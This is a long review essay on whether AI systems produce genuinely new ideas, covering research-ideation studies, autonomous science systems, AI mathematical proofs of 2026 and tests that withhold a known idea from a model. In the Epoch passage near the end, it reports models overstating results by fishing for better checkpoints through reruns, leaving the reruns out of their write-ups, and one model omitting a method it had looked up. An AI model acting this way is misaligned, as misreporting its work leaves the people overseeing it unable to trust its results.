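
Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ratings predicted how the ideas would turn out in practice. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, 19 of them human and 24 from AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. After the projects were carried out, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. On many of these measures, the ranking reversed and the human ideas scored higher.

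The fall in effectiveness is unsurprising, because some ideas don't work. The fall in novelty is more interesting, because the researchers were only supposed to make small changes to the ideas. It suggests that reviewers of a proposal are partly rating the project they imagine, and that AI proposals tend to make them imagine a better project than the one carried out. Reviewers also haven't read everything and may not recognize a familiar method under an unfamiliar name, so a novelty rating shows only that an idea is new to the reviewer.

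In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi gave 50 AI-generated research documents to 13 experts and asked them to look for earlier work that each document resembled, rather than to score its novelty. The experts found that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work, without giving credit. The researchers checked these cases with the original papers' authors. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for finding them because the wording differed even where the method was the same.

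With 12 cases in 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent. Judging whether AI is worse than people would require the same search through human proposals. Still, the result weakens the first study's finding about novelty. One matching paper proves that someone already had the idea, but a literature search that finds nothing may have used the wrong words.

### Systems that do the analysis themselves

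Si's participants had to write the code and run the experiments. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, does much of that work itself. A scientist gives it a dataset and an open-ended objective. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos then alternates between analyzing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. It keeps a shared record of its findings so that later steps can build on earlier ones. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues report that the system reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code in a typical run.

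Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4 percent of them accurate. The share differed a lot by type of statement:

| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |

The last figure matters most because a discovery would normally be found in the interpretation. It corresponds to about 1.4 true statements for every false one in terms of the exchange rate between discovery and hallucination that Uzunoglu and colleagues derived, and some of the true ones will already be known. If a conclusion rests on five independent statements that are each 79.4 percent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only about 32 percent. A scientist who receives a Kosmos report therefore still has a lot of checking to do.

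Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings that people had already made but that Kosmos did not access during the run. One was that humidity during heating strongly affects the efficiency of a type of solar cell. In Boden's terms, these three were new to the machine but not to history. The other four were new contributions, such as evidence that higher levels of an enzyme called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart in humans. They apply known methods to known variables in existing data, so they are new cases or, at most, new combinations. Analyzing existing data can make a link like the one between SOD2 and scarring more credible, but testing it properly takes an experiment.

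Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, works with existing data and with new experiments, which people carry out in the laboratory. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proposes hypotheses, plans experiments, analyzes the results and suggests next steps. This is close to the loop Felin and Holweg admired in the Wright brothers, in which a guess leads to data nobody had before.

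The researchers applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested that a drug might help by making cells at the back of the eye better at clearing debris. Laboratory tests of its first candidates supported the idea, and Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to measure which genes the treated cells were using. It eventually selected ripasudil, which doctors already use for the eye disease glaucoma. According to Nature Asia, nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. The drug has not been through a clinical trial for that disease.

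Some readers found the idea obvious. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replied, "Everyone can debate how obvious it was". The developers agreed that it was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a move that astonished experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Using an eye drug to treat another eye disease is a new combination of closely related ideas, but if it works, patients will benefit just as much as they would from a more surprising one.

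### A new molecule in patients, and materials that may not be new

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has gone further than any of these candidates. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. One AI system identified the protein TNIK as a target, and another designed a molecule to block it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 71 patients in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving which treatment.

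The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Twelve of the 17 patients on placebo had at least one adverse event, compared with 15 of the 18 on the highest single daily dose, 60 milligrams. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the 60-milligram group (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

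That is encouraging, since the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But if we treat the two groups as independent, these intervals imply a difference of about 119 milliliters, with a range from roughly −11 to 249, which just includes no effect. A larger and longer trial would be needed to determine whether the effect is real.

The molecule did not exist before, but it is new in the same way as the next string of carbon atoms in Boden's example of the exploring chemist. The link between TNIK and this lung disease is a new combination. A trial can't establish either kind of novelty, because a drug known for fifty years could produce the same results.

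It can be difficult to establish even that a material is new, because researchers must identify it before they can check whether anyone has made it before. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted over 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reexamined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had produced no new materials. Many of the samples were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had assumed that each element has its own positions.

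### Looking for ideas that people are unlikely to have

Language models seem to find familiar combinations partly because they learn from what people have already written. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) try to steer a search away from these combinations and toward research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose.

The researchers started with 16,068 papers about language models. A language model broke each paper into short statements of its methods, and a clustering program grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". An average paper contains between three and four atoms, so they treated a research direction as a set of three. There are 3,353,896 such sets, few enough to score them all.

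The first score is coherence. A small network learns to predict which atoms appear together in a paper. It gives a probability to each atom in a set in turn, and the set's coherence is the average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities. Sets of atoms that rarely appear together score lower. If the three atoms get probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is (−3.91 − 2.30 − 1.61)/3, or −2.61.

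The second score is availability. Another network learns to match some of the atoms an author has used with the rest of that author's work. It then estimates how well a new set of atoms fits each of 39,791 authors. The score is the median fit among the closest authors, so one author with very broad work doesn't make an idea look available to the whole field.

The researchers put coherence and unavailability on a common scale, as the number of standard deviations above average, and combined them:

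(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Suppose direction A scores 1 for coherence and 0 for unavailability, and direction B scores 0.2 and 1.5. With β at 0, A has the higher combined score, 1 to B's 0.2. With β at 0.7, the value Artiles and colleagues chose for generating ideas, B has the higher score, 1.11 to A's 0.3. This search is based on what a community of people has published, whereas the surprise-driven search in AutoDiscovery rewards changes in a model's own beliefs.

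To test the scores, the researchers rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and about 1.14 million sets of three atoms. They then counted how many of the 10,000 highest-ranked sets appeared in 2025 papers. A set was "strictly novel" if no earlier paper in the collection contained all three atoms.

| Weight on unavailability (β) | Sets that appeared in 2025 | Strictly novel sets among them |
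|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (expected) | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The coherence score predicts the field's direction very well, mostly because the field keeps repeating the same combinations. It is much weaker at predicting new combinations, where the best result was 40, a little over three times chance. At a weight of 0.6, the results are not far above chance. A match also means only that the atoms are the same. One of the top-ranked sets had the same three atoms as *Judge Decoding*, a well-regarded 2025 paper on making language models generate text faster, but someone still had to work out how to combine them.

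Checking whether later papers confirm this system's suggestions is an awkward test, because the system searches for ideas that people won't have. If a 2025 paper confirms a suggestion, somebody had the idea after all. If nobody publishes a suggestion, it could have been out of people's reach, or it could have been bad.

Artiles and colleagues therefore also had people rate the ideas. Claude Opus 4.7 turned each set of atoms into a short proposal, and ten raters with postgraduate training reviewed 40 of them. Proposals based on the system's sets and on sets Claude chose itself both averaged 4.03 overall. Those based on random sets averaged 3.75, slightly above the 3.68 for sets Gemini chose. The sample is small, but a capable model seems able to write a respectable proposal around almost any three atoms. That would help explain why the scores of the AI ideas in Si's study fell so much when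 people carried them out.

An automated research program then ran preliminary experiments on the same 40 ideas and wrote reports, which another language model compared in pairs. This time the random sets did clearly worst, with an average rank at the 30th percentile, while the system's ideas averaged the 63rd and Claude's the 57th. The judging model's choices matched those of individual human experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts matched one another 58 percent of the time. Its rankings are therefore some evidence of the ideas' quality, though weaker evidence than a real research project would provide.

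The system's clearest advantage was variety. The 300 sets Claude chose in separate requests were about as diverse as 56 completely different ideas, compared with 225 for the system's 300. During the automated research, 8 of Claude's 10 projects ended up being about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although only 2 had started there. None of the system's projects ended up being about interpretability.

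Artiles and colleagues point out that the availability score can't distinguish a direction nobody has thought of from one that researchers avoid because it is dangerous. The search can also produce only new combinations, since every atom comes from published papers. A concept like the electron would have to appear in those papers before the system could use it.

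## Did the AI mathematics of 2026 need new ideas?

The AI proofs that experts have explained so far combine known ideas in new ways, and none of them clearly needed a new concept. Even so, these proofs settled problems that people had failed to solve for decades, including one that mathematicians had long expected to need new concepts.

### Why mathematics is a cleaner test

A model can't copy the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but some "open" problems have solutions that people have forgotten. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* says that before 2025, AI's strength in mathematics seemed to lie in finding old proofs in obscure references. A forgotten proof is an unlikely explanation for success on famous problems, because many specialists have studied them closely.

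Mathematics also has a strict verifier. In the programming language Lean, an author spells out every step of a proof, and the computer accepts a step only if it follows logically. In November 2026 Alessandro Masullo announced a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

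Lean confirms that a conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Lean also doesn't test whether an idea is new. A mathematical problem comes with an exact question and a way to recognize the answer, while Haloid's managers had neither for their copier.

### What AI proved

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who posed the problem | Who or what solved it |
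|---|---|---|---|
| April | Proof of Erdős problem 1196 | Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, 1966 | GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by Liam Price |
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Erdős, 1946 | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | A mathematician with Claude Fable 5 |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000, as a prize problem | OpenAI |
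| October | Proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | A weaker form of Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis | OpenAI |
| November 20 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| November 23 | Proof that VP ≠ VNP | Leslie Valiant, 1979 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |

OpenAI proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. De Toffoli and Duede recall in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI's announcement set off a heated dispute over how much people and AI had each contributed. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results that built on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

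VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the theorem shows that no shortcut for the permanent stays practical as tables grow. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) covers the two proofs.

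The quasi-Riemann proof was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent, so the famous successes come from a much larger number of attempts.

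### A map that nobody can undo

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made from polynomials. One such map sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). It preserves area everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map multiplies area (or volume, in higher dimensions) by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then some polynomial map undoes it.

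A single map refutes the conjecture if it meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place, because no map could then send both of them back. Rafi and Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, point out that the counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a vast number of candidates. They think the AI found it by combining learned intuition with extensive computer search.

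By the four levels of novelty, the counterexample is a new case of a known kind. Mathematicians already knew what a polynomial map was and what conditions a counterexample would have to meet. The result disproved a conjecture that many of them had tried to prove, so a new case can be important without containing a new concept.

### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs, because each inner point has four neighbors at that distance. Shrinking the grid so that one unit equals √5 grid steps, the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 2), produces more pairs, because each inner point then has eight neighbors one unit away. It has 16 if the unit is √65 steps, and 32 if the unit is √1,105 steps.

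These numbers are products of suitable primes (5, then 5 × 13, then 5 × 13 × 17), and each new prime doubles the number of neighbors. But the products grow fast, and the grid has to be large enough to contain the distance, so the number of pairs rises only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that no fixed ε above zero allows *n*^(1+ε) pairs for ever larger sets of points. OpenAI's model disproved this conjecture by proving that such an ε exists.

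Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Each grid point can be written as a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is not prime, because it splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and such splitting produces the extra neighbors. Doubling the number of neighbors in Erdős's grid requires a new prime each time. The model instead used larger number systems, where a single prime, such as 101, can split into many factors at once, so the number of neighbors multiplies without larger primes.

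However, not every combination of factors gives a usable neighbor. Combinations fall into classes, and two combinations give a number of length 1 only when they are in the same class. If 1,000 combinations fall into 10 classes, at least one class contains 100 or more, which gives at least 100 such numbers. The method works only if the number of combinations grows faster than the number of classes. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build endless sequences of number systems in which this can happen. The last step is to place the points in a space with many dimensions and project them onto the plane in a way that preserves the unit distances.

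Alon and colleagues trace the counting argument to earlier work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Others had already used the endless sequences to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The proof is a new combination of these ideas because it lets the number system grow without limit in this problem, where Erdős's grid had used only the smallest one. In Alon and colleagues' explicit example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed amount is enough to refute the conjecture.

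The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's Codex. The model's written reasoning includes the idea that the enormous complexity of some number systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This matches the proof, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Most experts believed the conjecture, so few had a reason to look for a counterexample.

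### A better way to divide numbers

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes. Mathematicians measure such a set by adding up 1/(*a* × log *a*) for every member *a*, using natural logarithms. The sum is about 0.16 for {6, 10, 15} and about 1.64 for the primes. Erdős problem 1196 is to prove that if every member is very large, the sum can't be much more than 1. The best earlier bound, by Jared Duker Lichtman, was about 1.399.

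*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) turned the output of GPT-5.4 Pro into a general method. The method starts from a large number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen factor. At 12, for example, it divides by 3 with a probability of 44 percent, and by 2 or 4 with a probability of 28 percent each. These probabilities come from a standard fact about factors, which for 12 is that log 3 + log 2 + log 2 = log 12.

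Each number in the chain divides the ones before it, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1. With the right choice of starting numbers, the probability of landing on *a* is close to 1/(*a* × log *a*), so the sum in Erdős's problem can't be much more than 1.

The proof's ingredients were old. Work on primitive sets since Erdős's 1935 paper had implicitly used a more rigid chain, which divides by the largest prime factor at each step and so always goes from 12 to 4 to 2 to 1. Yet nobody seems to have tried the weighted version. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who had attempted the problem began by translating it into the language of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro kept the original wording, and the mathematician Terence Tao pointed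 out that its solution implied a link to probability. Lichtman, whose record the proof broke, compared it to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

The solution is a new combination, but it comes closer to a new concept than the unit distance proof does. Alexeev and colleagues used the chains to prove another conjecture from 1966, shorten the proof of a third problem and settle a revised version of a fourth. Helping to solve several problems is part of what mathematicians mean by a concept. But the model produced only the first proof, after Price gave it only the problem statement. Eight people, with varying amounts of AI help, worked out how general the idea was.

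### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for *s* above 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. The values of *s* where the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how evenly the primes are spread. The hypothesis is that no zero has a real part above 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed limit below 1, and OpenAI's model proved it with a limit of 7/8.

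The difference matters for estimating the number of primes up to a number *x*. If no zero has a real part above *r*, the usual estimate is off by at most about *x*ʳ, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. For the roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to 10⁸⁰, the error is at most about 10⁷⁰ with a limit of 7/8 and about 10⁴⁰ with a limit of 1/2. Before October 2026, nobody had proved any fixed limit below 1.

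According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof of the hypothesis to need new concepts, but the AI's proof did not. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which were his own. The method relies on cubic Gauss sums, which are sums of complex numbers that record how remainders behave when cubed. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces this background to work by Samuel Patterson and Roger Heath-Brown in the 1970s and to formulas that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł published in 2024.

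This is also a new combination, and other mathematicians can already modify it. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) replaces cubes with fourth powers and moves the argument to the numbers *a* + *bi*. Ji's limit of 599/600 is much weaker than 7/8, but Ji aimed for a shorter and more readable proof.

### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis can't yet be placed on the four levels with any confidence. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organizations responsible for Lean announced the next day that the proof had passed their checks. Other mathematicians also ran it through several checking programs, in case one contained an error. The checks confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and exploits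 no loophole.

Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts could not make sense of the outline Alpöge posted with the code. One of them said the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously.

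Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler relative of the hypothesis that involves counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros.

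The proof replaces the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, an established operation that carries functions from one symmetric setting to another. Alpöge says that he proposed combining two ideas from a toy version of the problem and steered the work toward a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, which is 1,000 lifts for the first million numbers. Alpöge thinks this is the line that will astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits that he has little mastery of some of the theory. Quanta Magazine notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

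On that account, Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both known, and combining them was new. Using a chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros might be a new concept, but specialists would have to understand it and find it useful elsewhere before anyone could say so.

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* offers indirect evidence. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest of the five. However, Zador is not a mathematician, the sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names, and a longer proof has more room to touch many fields. The results are consistent with a proof that combined existing ideas from many fields, but the method can't detect a new concept.

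### Were the ideas original?

The unit distance proof divided opinion in May. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who explained the proof, as saying that AI models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". It also quotes François Charton, of the mathematics company Axiom, as saying that building theories is "completely out of reach right now". The two statements are compatible because Shankar was talking about an idea that solves a problem, and Charton about new tools and frameworks like those Andrew Wiles developed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

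In August, Rafi and Schneier took a position close to Charton's. They sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and said that none had required an extensive new theory. They thought that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to refute the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but that no such expert had a reason to try. On this view, AI's advantage is that it can draw on many fields without having to choose one.

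That explanation is plausible for the unit distance problem, but less so for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had strong reasons to work on it, and Dunn and Radziwiłł did not find the proof, even though it used their techniques. Rafi and Schneier also wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", which is hard to defend after October. Their two categories have held up better, since the quasi-Riemann proof is a new application of known techniques. They expected AI to be able to create new concepts "sooner rather than later".

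Shankar, Charton, and Rafi and Schneier all gave these opinions before the Riemann proof, so they were not judging it. Tao misjudged how soon it would come. According to Zador, Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October he said that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Alpöge and Claude may have found the kind of connection he described in March.

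Experts also mistakenly expected the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. When known ideas are enough to solve a problem, a solution that uses only those ideas doesn't show that the solver couldn't have produced new ones. The explained proofs are strong evidence that AI can combine known ideas in valuable new ways, but they leave open whether it can produce a new concept when a problem requires one.

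The same difficulty applies to human work. Mathematicians don't usually call each other's work unoriginal just because it builds on earlier theorems. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist quoted in Quanta Magazine, noted that the unit distance proof used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

Sometimes nobody can say whether an idea came from the mathematicians or the AI system. In January 2026, Ravi Vakil and two colleagues reported on a problem about the ways a sphere can sit inside certain high-dimensional spaces. A system built on Google's Gemini proved a simple case, and its proof revealed a structure that suggested the general argument to them. They sketched that argument and the system filled in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked Quanta Magazine. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?"

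### Proof without understanding

De Toffoli and Duede, who wrote after the Riemann proof, object to it on different grounds. For most of history, they argue, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true and could share them with others. A formal proof doesn't require anyone to understand it, because a machine can check it. They think mathematicians should expect a proof to be intelligible and give insight.

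This disagreement is about what a proof is for. The Lean code establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so mathematicians can now rely on the hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that ordinary written proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to know how it works, and the 17 million unread lines of code are of little use for that.

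Understanding may also come later than the proof. McBurnett reports that within about ten days, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines. Reading them at one line a second would take about ten working days. Jimmie Adriazola, a mathematician at Arizona State University, directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies which steps are still taken on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

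Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying. He thinks the most valuable part is finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". For example, OpenAI's model used several primes in its proof of the unit distance result, and Will Sawin saw after reading it that one was enough. Tao called AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because its explanations spend too long on trivial points and too little time on the interesting ones.

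### Who asked the questions?

People had posed every problem in the table, and had posed most of them decades before language models existed. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems for its October release. Specialists supply the questions even for First Proof, a benchmark drawn from unpublished research. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi in May that choosing what to study is "more a judgement call" and that people would keep doing it for a while.

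One result is a partial exception. Quanta Magazine describes how Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians studied networks that show the ways to shuffle a deck of cards, looking for cases in which a certain measure of complexity is large. They had AlphaEvolve search overnight, and it wrote a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2. The mathematicians studied the cases it produced and found enormous cubes in many dimensions, a structure that had gone unnoticed for 50 years. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes", Ellenberg said, but it was the mathematicians who recognized that the cubes were interesting.

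Alpöge draws a similar lesson from the Riemann proof. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, better definitions would allow a much shorter proof, and finding them would be a harder test of whether a machine can form a new concept.

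## Can a model invent an idea that was withheld from it?

Researchers can test a model's originality by giving it a problem that people have already solved and making sure it has never seen the idea that solved it. In such tests, models have reached some unpublished mathematical arguments, but they have not matched a new method for training AI or answered open-ended research questions well enough for publication.

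### What withholding an idea controls

When a model fails on an open problem, nobody knows whether any solver could have succeeded. With a problem that a person has already solved, researchers know a solution exists and can compare it with the model's.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list factors that announcements of solved open problems don't control for. Companies publicize successes and not failures, and they often don't disclose the cost or how much people guided the model. It is also hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Their benchmark gives every model the same 68 open Erdős problems, $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, and the other four systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom say that such a benchmark controls for all of these factors except overlap with the literature. Withholding an idea from a model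 can control for that overlap too, if the idea doesn't leak.

A withheld idea can still reach the model through the training data, a web search, or an earlier paper that contains most of it. The wording of the task can also provide a hint. In an experiment by Prime Intellect, for example, agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. They know from the start that a method better than their baseline exists, whereas the Wright brothers had no assurance that powered flight was possible.

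### A training method the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI withheld a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced the method in January 2026. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a whole attempt a single score, so if a 200-token program crashes, the score doesn't show which tokens caused the crash. In SDPO, the model rereads its attempt with the error message and gives each token a new probability. Training then shifts the model toward the new probabilities, which provides a correction for each token without a stronger model as a teacher.

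Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 percent. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol would have scored 51.5. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent of SDPO's gain, close to no improvement, according to the full report of the same title (Owen, 2026).

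Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both models barely acknowledged the existing work that their methods relied on.

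Epoch then tried two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method it derived from a partial version of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, but the model had searched for that name in its starting code. Someone who read only the write-up could have mistaken the method for a rediscovery. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, the model did not match the paper's score.

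A low score on this test can therefore mean either that a model lacked the idea or that it could not make the idea work. Sol and Fable 5 seem to have lacked it, but the later trials show that having it would not have been enough. The test also has no human comparison. Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most researchers with the same budget and instructions would probably not have invented anything as good as SDPO.

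### Two unpublished research questions

Epoch's models had a score to improve, but much research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and had an agent work on each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

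The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing for experiments, and web access. On their own, they reviewed the literature, did all the engineering (including repairing crashed machines), ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

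The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and the original authors said these resembled their own early approaches. But the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

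AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws while the agents were working. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. When the researchers reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days and failed in similar ways. Unlike Epoch's models, these agents did not hide or misrepresent results to make their papers look better.

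The agents reached the experts' first ideas but not their later ones. Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. No person attempted the same questions in six days, which is much less time than the original authors spent. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they read the logs.

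### Choosing well from a list that lacks the answer

The criticism that AI agents choose experiments poorly may already be out of date. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. A person or a model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming skill did not matter.

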